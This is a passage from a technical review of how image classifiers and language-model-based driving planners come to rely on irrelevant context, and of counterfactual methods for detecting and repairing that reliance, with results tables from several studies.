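| ResNet50 | Kernel SHAP | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| ResNet50 | GradCAM | 91.9% | 90.4% |

The sign usually received less importance when its surroundings were informative, but for ConvNeXt-Small the two methods showed changes in opposite directions. The sign's measured importance also depends far more on the network and method than on the correlation, so there is no obvious threshold for an acceptable classifier.

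Even with random backgrounds, Kernel SHAP attributed about a third of the importance for ConvNeXt-Small's predictions to the area outside the sign. One likely reason is that a network has to compare the sign with its background to detect the sign's outline. When Sielemann and colleagues trained the network only on triangular signs, whose outlines don't help tell them apart, the share of importance on the sign rose by 7 percentage points.

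The correlation between signs and their surroundings hardly affected accuracy. ConvNeXt-Small, trained on frontal signs in their likely surroundings, scored 99.89% on similar images and 99.80% on images with random backgrounds. The version trained on random backgrounds scored 99.88% and 99.83%, respectively. In all comparisons, networks trained with likely surroundings did slightly but consistently better on test images with likely surroundings.

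Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background is not harmful in itself. That is reasonable for traffic signs, because the sign alone is almost always enough to identify it, and the surroundings only distinguish town from countryside. The evidence for whether a car can move forward is harder to interpret, so a classifier judging this could gain more from context in training and lose more when the context changes.

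### Removing objects from training images

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, used edited images both to measure reliance on context and to reduce it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an object that covers less than 30% of the image, and cut it out using its annotated outline.
2. Fill the hole with a plausible background, using a network trained for that purpose.
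3. Keep the labels for everything else in the image.
4. Train on the original and edited images together.

The repair was applied to UperNet, a network that labels every pixel, using the general-purpose image collection ADE20k. Before the repair, removing a car noticeably changed how well the network outlined the road in 21% of images and the sidewalk in 22%. Afterward, these figures fell to 9% and 14%.

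A network could achieve that improvement just by getting used to the edits, so results on unedited photographs are better evidence. These scores are the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, where 1 is perfect:

| Test photographs | Road, before | Road, after | Sidewalk, before | Sidewalk, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cars | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
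| Without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The repair improved performance where the usual context was missing but slightly worsened it for sidewalks where that context was present. A large performance gap remains between photographs with and without cars, although those without cars may also be harder for other reasons.

The choice of objects to remove mattered. When Shetty and colleagues chose them at random, the average score over all 140 classes fell from 0.377 to 0.320, because they often picked large objects that are difficult to erase. The score rose to 0.385 when they removed mainly objects that the network already recognised well and penalised it for still detecting them.

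### Adding counterfactuals with corrected labels

Random removal can weaken a correlation without eliminating it. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, examined a classifier that detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in images with people but only 41.2% in images without them. Their method, SPIRE, counts how often the two objects appear together and then adds edited images until neither predicts the other. They illustrate the difference with 200 images:

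| Image contains | Original | After random removal | After SPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 55 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 110 | 90 |

In the original images, 90% of those with a person and 10% of those without contain a racket. Random removal changes these shares to 62% and 33%, so a person's presence still helps predict a racket. SPIRE makes both shares 50% by adding 80 racket-only images and 80 person-only images. It makes 40 of the racket-only images by erasing the person from images with both, and 40 by adding a racket to images with neither. It makes the person-only images the same way, with the roles of person and racket swapped.

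When a driving classifier is trained on edited images, each label must match the edited scene, not the classifier's answer to it. If a search adds a red gleam to a façade and the answer changes from Move Forward to Stop, the correct label is still Move Forward, and training on Stop would reinforce the fault. If the edit turns the traffic light itself red, the label must change to Stop.

The edits can also introduce a new spurious cue. Plumb and colleagues point out that if grey boxes hide people only in images that contain rackets, a classifier can learn that a grey box means a racket. Likewise, if every image with a façade redrawn by a generator had the label Move Forward, the generator's slightly blurred texture would predict that label. Adding similar façades to scenes where the car can't move forward would prevent this.

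Some methods replace the whole background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) assumes that a foreground object, not the background, determines the label. This assumption fits street scenes less well, because the correct action depends on where the vehicles are on the road, so swapping only the building façades would be safer.

Counterfactual training has worked on at least one standard test outside driving. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports a 12% gain in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training on WaterBirds, a collection of bird images with misleading backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handles worst.

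### Retraining with feedback

SPIRE normally looks for spurious cues among objects that annotators have outlined. It removes one kind of object at a time and counts how often the classifier's answer changes, and a person then decides which of these dependencies are spurious. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) doesn't need the outlines, because the classifier's own counterfactuals can reveal the cue:

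1. Generate counterfactuals for the training and validation images.
2. Ask a teacher, who can be a person or another model, for the correct label of each edited image.
3. If the teacher says that the correct answer has changed, discard the image, because the classifier responded to something relevant.
4. If the teacher says that the correct answer is still the same, add the image to the dataset with its original label.
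5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

In a street scene, a CFKD teacher would keep the original label when only a façade had changed. The teacher would also keep "cannot move forward" when a traffic light turned green but a stopped car still blocked the way. CFKD could therefore correct a classifier that gives too much weight to a relevant cue, such as the light, as well as one that relies on a spurious cue, such as the façade.

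Feedback accuracy is the share of counterfactuals for which the teacher agrees that the answer changed. It should rise as the classifier improves, so a developer can track progress without knowing which images contain the cue. It requires good counterfactuals, since a teacher can't correct a dependence that the edits never show.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) reports that CFKD outperformed the alternatives on five datasets. Delzer and Bender both worked on that paper, so their later reproducibility study is not an independent test of CFKD.

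### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods on five datasets, none of them from driving. They made two versions of each dataset except Follicles, which was too small, giving nine tests. The other eight versions each had only 1,000 images for training and validation, with 8 training and 2 validation images for each of the rarest combinations of class and cue.

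The other four methods need labels that show which images contain the cue:

- **DFR** retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the network's internal features that represents the cue, and removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

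The table shows six of the nine tests. Each score is the average of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and cue, in per cent:

| Task and spurious cue | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
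| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| The same, with a weaker correlation | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine tests and second in two. It failed only on the cancer images with the weaker correlation, where average accuracy didn't improve and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the counterfactuals but could not find the cause.

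The conditions partly favoured CFKD. Its teacher was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which a developer with only biased data wouldn't have. DFR had to reuse training images that the classifier had mostly memorised, although its inventors recommend new ones. But the other four methods received perfect labels for the cue, which are also rare in practice.

When Delzer and Bender tried to infer the cue labels by grouping similar heat maps, they got usable labels for only five of the nine tests. RR-ClArC's score on the watermark test fell from 68.7% to 57.0% with inferred labels. CFKD was unaffected because it doesn't use these labels.

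Choosing the best version of a repaired network was also partly luck, because accuracy measured on a group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A developer trying to remove a rare cue from a driving classifier, such as a red gleam on a façade, would have the same problem unless they collected or created more examples.

### When a repair can hurt

Context can help when the decisive object is small, distant or hidden. If a lorry hides a traffic light, a row of waiting cars suggests that the light is red. Shetty and colleagues consider some of their network's dependencies on context harmless, such as recognising a pot by the plant in it.

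Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how the classifier uses the cue. In the invented example at the start, suppose a repair leaves each classifier with only the road evidence. The façade-only classifier loses 5 points in the training city and gains 40 in the new one. The classifier that uses façades only in hard scenes loses 7.4 points in the training city and gains 1.6 in the new one. A developer might leave the second classifier unrepaired if the car will never leave the training city.

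Shetty and colleagues measured a similar loss. With only three classes (car, road and sidewalk) and the full training set, object removal lowered the overall score from 0.774 to 0.742 and raised the score on single-class images only from 0.670 to 0.675. Object removal helped more when the training set contained no single-class images, raising the score on them from 0.520 to 0.646.

A repair inside the network can also damage a relevant feature. According to Delzer and Bender, P-ClArC works well only if the cue and the relevant features point in nearly independent directions. If a driving classifier detects red patches wherever they appear, the direction for red façades is probably close to the one for red traffic lights. Removing the façade direction could then make the classifier miss real signals. Training on edited images is less risky because the dataset can include both recoloured façades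 with unchanged labels and recoloured traffic lights with new labels.

Removing one cue may also make a classifier rely more on another. Training still rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a classifier that can no longer use red façades might use the brightness of the street instead. Delzer and Bender found signs of such alternative cues in the test on blond hair, where the heat maps often formed groups by background colour instead of gender. They didn't measure whether removing one cue shifts reliance to another, because each of their datasets had only one designated cue.

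### The missing test on driving scenes

No published study seems to have used counterfactuals to find a cue in a driving classifier, retrained the classifier to ignore it, and measured the gain on new scenes. Existing results make such a gain plausible, but they come from other tasks and mostly involve cues the researchers chose in advance.

A developer could run the test with the DenseNet121 that responds to gleams. They would train one copy on extra scenes with red and green gleams painted on the façades and the labels unchanged, and a control copy on the same scenes with the façades recoloured in other ways. The control would separate the effect of removing the cue from the general benefit of more varied images. The developer would then test both copies on unedited photographs from a city not in the training data. Coloured light on façades may be rare, so they would need to report accuracy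 on those scenes separately, as well as on ordinary scenes with red and green traffic lights.

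## Do driving models built on language models depend on irrelevant context too?

Some evidence suggests that driving models built on language models also depend on irrelevant context, although nobody seems to have tested them with coloured gleams on buildings. One planner that reads text can give more weight to a vehicle's sideways drift than to the risk of a collision, and a camera-based model changed its planned path when researchers erased fire hydrants. Other experiments show only that a model's internal activations contain information about a feature, which doesn't mean that the feature affects its driving.

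### Models that produce words and paths

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts those lists into the format a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. A vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car.

Some planners have no camera input. In *LC-LLM* (2024), a language model reads a written description of motorway traffic and predicts whether a vehicle will change lanes and where it will go. Such a planner can't respond to a façade that the description leaves out, but it can pick up spurious cues in the text, such as the last digit of a speed.

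Many of these models write out their reasoning, but counterfactuals are still needed to test what determines their actions. Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of a driving model called AutoVLA and measured how its action changed. On two sets of driving events, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler had a larger effect than changing its description of the scene. A written statement that the light is red is therefore weak evidence that the light determined the path.

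### Image pairs from a simulator

For *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) created sets of street images in CARLA, a driving simulator. The images in each set are identical except for one concept:

- **Presence:** whether there is a pedestrian or a traffic barrel ahead.
- **Count:** how many pedestrians or barrels there are, from zero to four.
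- **Spatial relationship:** which of a truck's blinkers is on, or which side of the road a pedestrian is on.
- **Orientation:** whether a pedestrian or a bicycle is heading left or right.

They placed the objects at distances from 5 to 50 metres.

A simulator controls edits much more exactly than a learned generator, which may leave a shadow behind or alter a nearby wall. The simulator renders the whole street again, so the rest of the picture stays the same apart from small rendering variations. Its edits, like those of GIFT's image editor, also can't contain a hidden adversarial pattern.

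The main drawback of a simulator is that it is less realistic. CARLA has simpler textures, more uniform materials and a narrower range of objects than real streets. Simulator tests also cover only the changes that somebody thinks to make, whereas a counterfactual search can expose a cue that nobody suspected. A developer could combine the two approaches, for example by rendering a red gleam on a simulated wall to test the cue that *STEEX* and ACE found.

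### What the models encode

Theodoridis and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer:

probe score = W · f + b

Here f is the list of activations at one layer, averaged over the image and standardised, and W and b are learned. If this weighted sum separates the two versions of a scene, the layer encodes the concept linearly. The test scenes came from a simulated town not used to train the probes.

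All the models had fewer than 4 billion parameters, small enough to be candidates for a car's onboard computer. They encoded the presence of an object almost perfectly at up to 20 metres, but less well from 30 metres. The vision encoders did not explicitly encode which blinker was on, but at short distances this information became easy to read in the middle layers of the language model. No layer reliably encoded the direction in which a pedestrian was walking.

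A model can also encode a concept and still answer incorrectly. The results below are for DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, with the object at the shortest distance tested:

| Question | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| How many pedestrians are ahead? | 83.4% | 82.2% | 20% |
| On which side of the road is the pedestrian? | 63.0% | 99.0% | 50% |
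| Which blinker is on? | 50.0% | 89.2% | 50% |
| In which direction is the pedestrian walking? | 50.0% | 66.6% | 50% |

The probe here reads only the activations from which the model produces its next word. Theodoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer a cognitive failure if the information is in the activations, as with the blinkers, and a perceptual failure if it is missing, as it largely is for walking direction.

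To find out whether the encoded concepts affected the output, they pushed the activations in the direction that the probe had learned:

new activations = f + α · s

Here f is the model's original activations, s is the probe's direction and α sets the strength of the push. Pushing from "person" to "no person" removed the person from the model's description of the image and left the rest accurate. This worked in at least 94% of the valid pedestrian cases for every model, although a case counted as a success if any tested value of α worked. Pushing DriveFusionQA from one pedestrian to two worked in only 3 of 38 cases, even though its activations encoded the count well.

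None of these concepts is irrelevant context, so the study doesn't test for reliance on spurious cues. It does show why a probe alone can't establish reliance. A probe might well find a façade's colour in a general-purpose vision encoder, but that would be harmless if recolouring the façade never changed the car's action.

The simulated images seem to be a reasonable guide to real ones for the simplest concepts. On real photographs of pedestrians about 5 metres away, the probes trained on CARLA images identified presence with 82% to 98% accuracy and count with 62% to 90%. Theodoridis and colleagues did not test spatial relationships or orientation on real photographs.

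### Edits to real driving images

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SparseWAM*, edited the background of real driving images. Their planner compresses each camera frame into 16 lists of numbers, called registers, and predicts future registers along with the car's path. They used an image generator to turn day into night and to add rain. For comparison, they also removed the vehicle ahead or inserted a pedestrian. There were 400 image pairs for each kind of edit, and they measured how far each edit moved the encoder's output:

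shift = ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ / ‖z(x)‖

Here z(x) is the encoder's output for the original image and z(x′) its output for the edited one.

| Encoder | Shift from road-user edits | Shift from night and rain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseWAM registers | 0.736 | 0.520 | 1.41 |
| DINOv2 | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.189 | 0.551 | 0.34 |
| Wan2.2 VAE | 0.206 | 1.061 | 0.19 |

The other three are general-purpose encoders. The registers respond much more strongly than these encoders to changes in road users, but their response to night and rain is only slightly weaker than V-JEPA's, so they still encode a good deal of the background.

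Yang and colleagues compared only the encoder's outputs, so this experiment measures whether the model encodes the context, not whether its planned paths depend on it. A planner could ignore the part of the registers that changes at night. Night and rain are also imperfect examples of irrelevant context, since a careful driver slows down on a wet road.

*What Do They See?* measures changes in the planned path, which is closer to what a test of reliance needs. The model is Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model, and the edits remove one object at a time from 210 real street scenes, giving 3,062 edited images. The effect of a removal is the average distance between the two planned paths:

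average deviation = (1/T) · Σ ‖p′_t − p_t‖

Here p_t and p′_t are the planned positions at time t before and after the edit, each averaged over several sampled paths, and T is the number of time steps.

Some of the results are sensible. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one. But removing a fire hydrant moved it by 0.54 metres, more than the 0.35 metres for a car. In one scene, the most influential object was one the detector had labelled a tennis racket. In another, a pedestrian who had already crossed the road had more influence than one stepping into the car's path.

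These examples are suggestive, but much of the effect may be noise. Only 39.7% of the objects ranked among the three most influential in their scene stayed there across runs with three random seeds. That is above chance, but low enough that a single surprising ranking is weak evidence. The paper also doesn't report how far the path moves when the model is rerun on an unedited image, the kind of baseline Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used to set their thresholds. The hydrant average comes from only 17 hydrants, while many of the 1,566 cars were probably parked or far away.

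The test conditions were also unusual for Alpamayo 1, which received a single still image from the front camera while its other camera inputs were blank. A model without most of its normal input may depend more on what remains.

*Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* reports a similar problem in SparseDrive, a planner that isn't built on a language model. Removing a road user changed the plan by an average of 0.056 for the 150 flagged as spurious and 0.041 for the 64 that mattered. That comparison exaggerates the problem if the method flags road users partly because they have a large influence. The average change was only 0.005 for another 3,151 road users outside the car's corridor, so most irrelevant traffic hardly affected the plan.

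All three studies either leave the buildings unchanged or change them only as part of a whole-image edit. A more direct test would be to recolour only the façades and measure how a vision-language-action model's path changes, which existing tools can already do.

### Changing a written scene

A text planner needs a different kind of counterfactual search, because text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. A computer can follow a gradient from 98.21 to 98.20 as numbers, but a language model reads them as tokens, or pieces of text, and a blend of two tokens isn't text at all. Cardiel, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *DRIV-EX*, separate the search for a useful change from the writing of the new description:

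1. Represent each token by its embedding, the list of numbers that the planner uses for it.
2. Replace each embedding with the nearest real token, run the planner, and measure how far it is from the target decision.
3. Follow the gradient to shift the embeddings towards that decision.
4. Have a second language model, trained on traffic descriptions, rewrite the scene one token at a time.
5. Repeat 15 times, and return the description that changes the decision while staying closest to the original.

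The second language model does the job that a generator does for images. At each position, it chooses the token with the highest total score:

next token = the token v that maximises  fluency(v) + B(v) + B′(v)

The fluency term favours text that reads like a normal traffic description. B favours tokens close to the shifted embedding, and B′ favours tokens close to the original one. Only variable details, such as a vehicle's speed, type or position, may change.

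Cardiel and colleagues trained versions of LC-LLM on highD, a dataset of traffic on German motorways, using three different language models. They then chose scenes in which the recorded manoeuvre implied a collision within four seconds if speeds stayed constant, but the planner had predicted something safe. The search tried to switch the planner to the dangerous manoeuvre. A full success also had to follow the description's template and stay very similar to the original:

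| Method | Decision changed, Llama3 | Full success, Llama3 | Full success, Mistral | Full success, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAB, adapted | 46.7% | 41.3% | 38.8% | 24.4% |
| PEZ, adapted | 97.3% | 49.3% | 57.1% | 30.0% |
| GCG | 98.7% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 13.3% |
| DRIV-EX | 64.0% | 61.3% | 69.4% | 34.4% |

The other three methods come from earlier work on controlling or attacking language models. On Llama3, GCG and PEZ change the decision more often than DRIV-EX, but many of their edits break the template. DRIV-EX has more successes than GCG on Llama3, but only by two scenes out of 75, and Cardiel and colleagues tuned the methods on those same scenes. Its lead on Mistral is more convincing, with 34 successes out of 49 compared with 28 for the next best method.

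An optional last step restores groups of changed tokens to their original values and checks whether the decision still changes. This removes unnecessary edits and raises the success rate on Qwen2.5 from 34.4% to 55.6%. Image methods could use a similar step to check whether changing the decision required a gleam on a building as well as a brake light.

### The biases that DRIV-EX exposed

Cardiel and colleagues first planted two biases in the Llama3 planner. In one training set, vehicles moving left were always cars and vehicles moving right were always trucks. In the other, the last digit of each surrounding vehicle's speed indicated the correct answer: 1, 4 or 7 for a left lane change, 2, 5 or 8 for staying in lane, and 3, 6 or 9 for a right lane change.

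The planner depended heavily on the digit, a purely spurious cue. Its F1 score was 0.99 on data with the same pattern, 0.43 on ordinary data, and 0.06 when the pattern was reversed.

DRIV-EX recovered both biases. It changed the vehicle type in 17 of 19 cases, and 16 of those changes matched the planted rule. It also changed 52.9% of the 135 telltale digits, compared with 5.3% of the other tokens. About 64% of the changed digits matched the rule, roughly twice what random changes would produce.

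For the planner trained on the original data, the search most often changed the vehicle's own sideways speed. Among 33 counterfactuals that switched "keep lane" to a dangerous right lane change, more than half altered this speed, typically making the vehicle drift faster to the right. In a smaller set of examples, a forward speed above 97 km/h pushed the planner towards a left lane change, perhaps because drivers in the training data speed up to overtake.

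Sideways speed is a relevant cue for predicting lane changes, which is what LC-LLM was designed to do. A vehicle drifting quickly to the right probably is changing lanes, whether or not that is safe. The cue becomes a problem when the same model serves as a planner, because a sign that a manoeuvre has begun then outweighs evidence that it will cause a crash. This resembles the classifier in which a green light outweighed a stopped car, and the inertia problem in imitation learning.

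Removing sideways speed and acceleration from the descriptions reduced predicted collisions only from 753 to 736 in about 24,000 scenes. The planner may have used other signs of sideways motion, such as the vehicle's recent positions, which were still in the descriptions.

### Edited scenes from video models

A driving world model generates video of what a car's camera would record if the car took a given action. These models could in principle supply edited driving scenes that are more realistic than a simulator's. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show that the usual way of running them can leave out events that really happened.

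Suppose a recording shows a car emerging from a side street, and a developer wants to know what the camera would have recorded if the driver had accelerated. The usual method gives the world model only the video from before the car emerged, together with the new action:

usual prediction: p(Y | H, a′)

counterfactual: p(Y under a′ | H, F)

Here Y is the new video, H is the earlier part of the recording, a′ is the new action and F is what the camera recorded next. Without F, the model has no information showing that a car was about to emerge, so it may generate a convincing video of an empty junction.

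Real recordings can't show the correct answer because each drive happens only once, so Zhang and colleagues ran the same CARLA scenes several times. This gave them 186 test cases, each with a one-second prediction. They scored each generated video by its similarity to two simulated ones, where 1 means it matches the correct video and 0 means it matches a video in which the event never happened.

| World model | Usual prediction | With the recorded evidence |
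|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 | 0.67 |

To supply the missing evidence, they estimated each recorded pixel's depth and moved the pixel to where the camera would have captured it under the new action. The world model then filled the gaps. Moving the pixels accounted for nearly all the improvement, and using frames from half a second too early lowered the scores to about 0.4.

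Both world models were tested on simulated images unlike their training data, which may have lowered their scores. The method also assumes that other road users don't react to the car's new action, which is reasonable for a second but not for much longer.

Losing a car would be a serious error in a counterfactual explanation. If a developer asked a video model for the same street with a differently coloured façade and the emerging car disappeared, the developer couldn't attribute a change in the driving model's path to the façade. Pasting only the edited façade into the recording, the control suggested for *STEEX*, would prevent this, because recolouring a façade doesn't move the camera.
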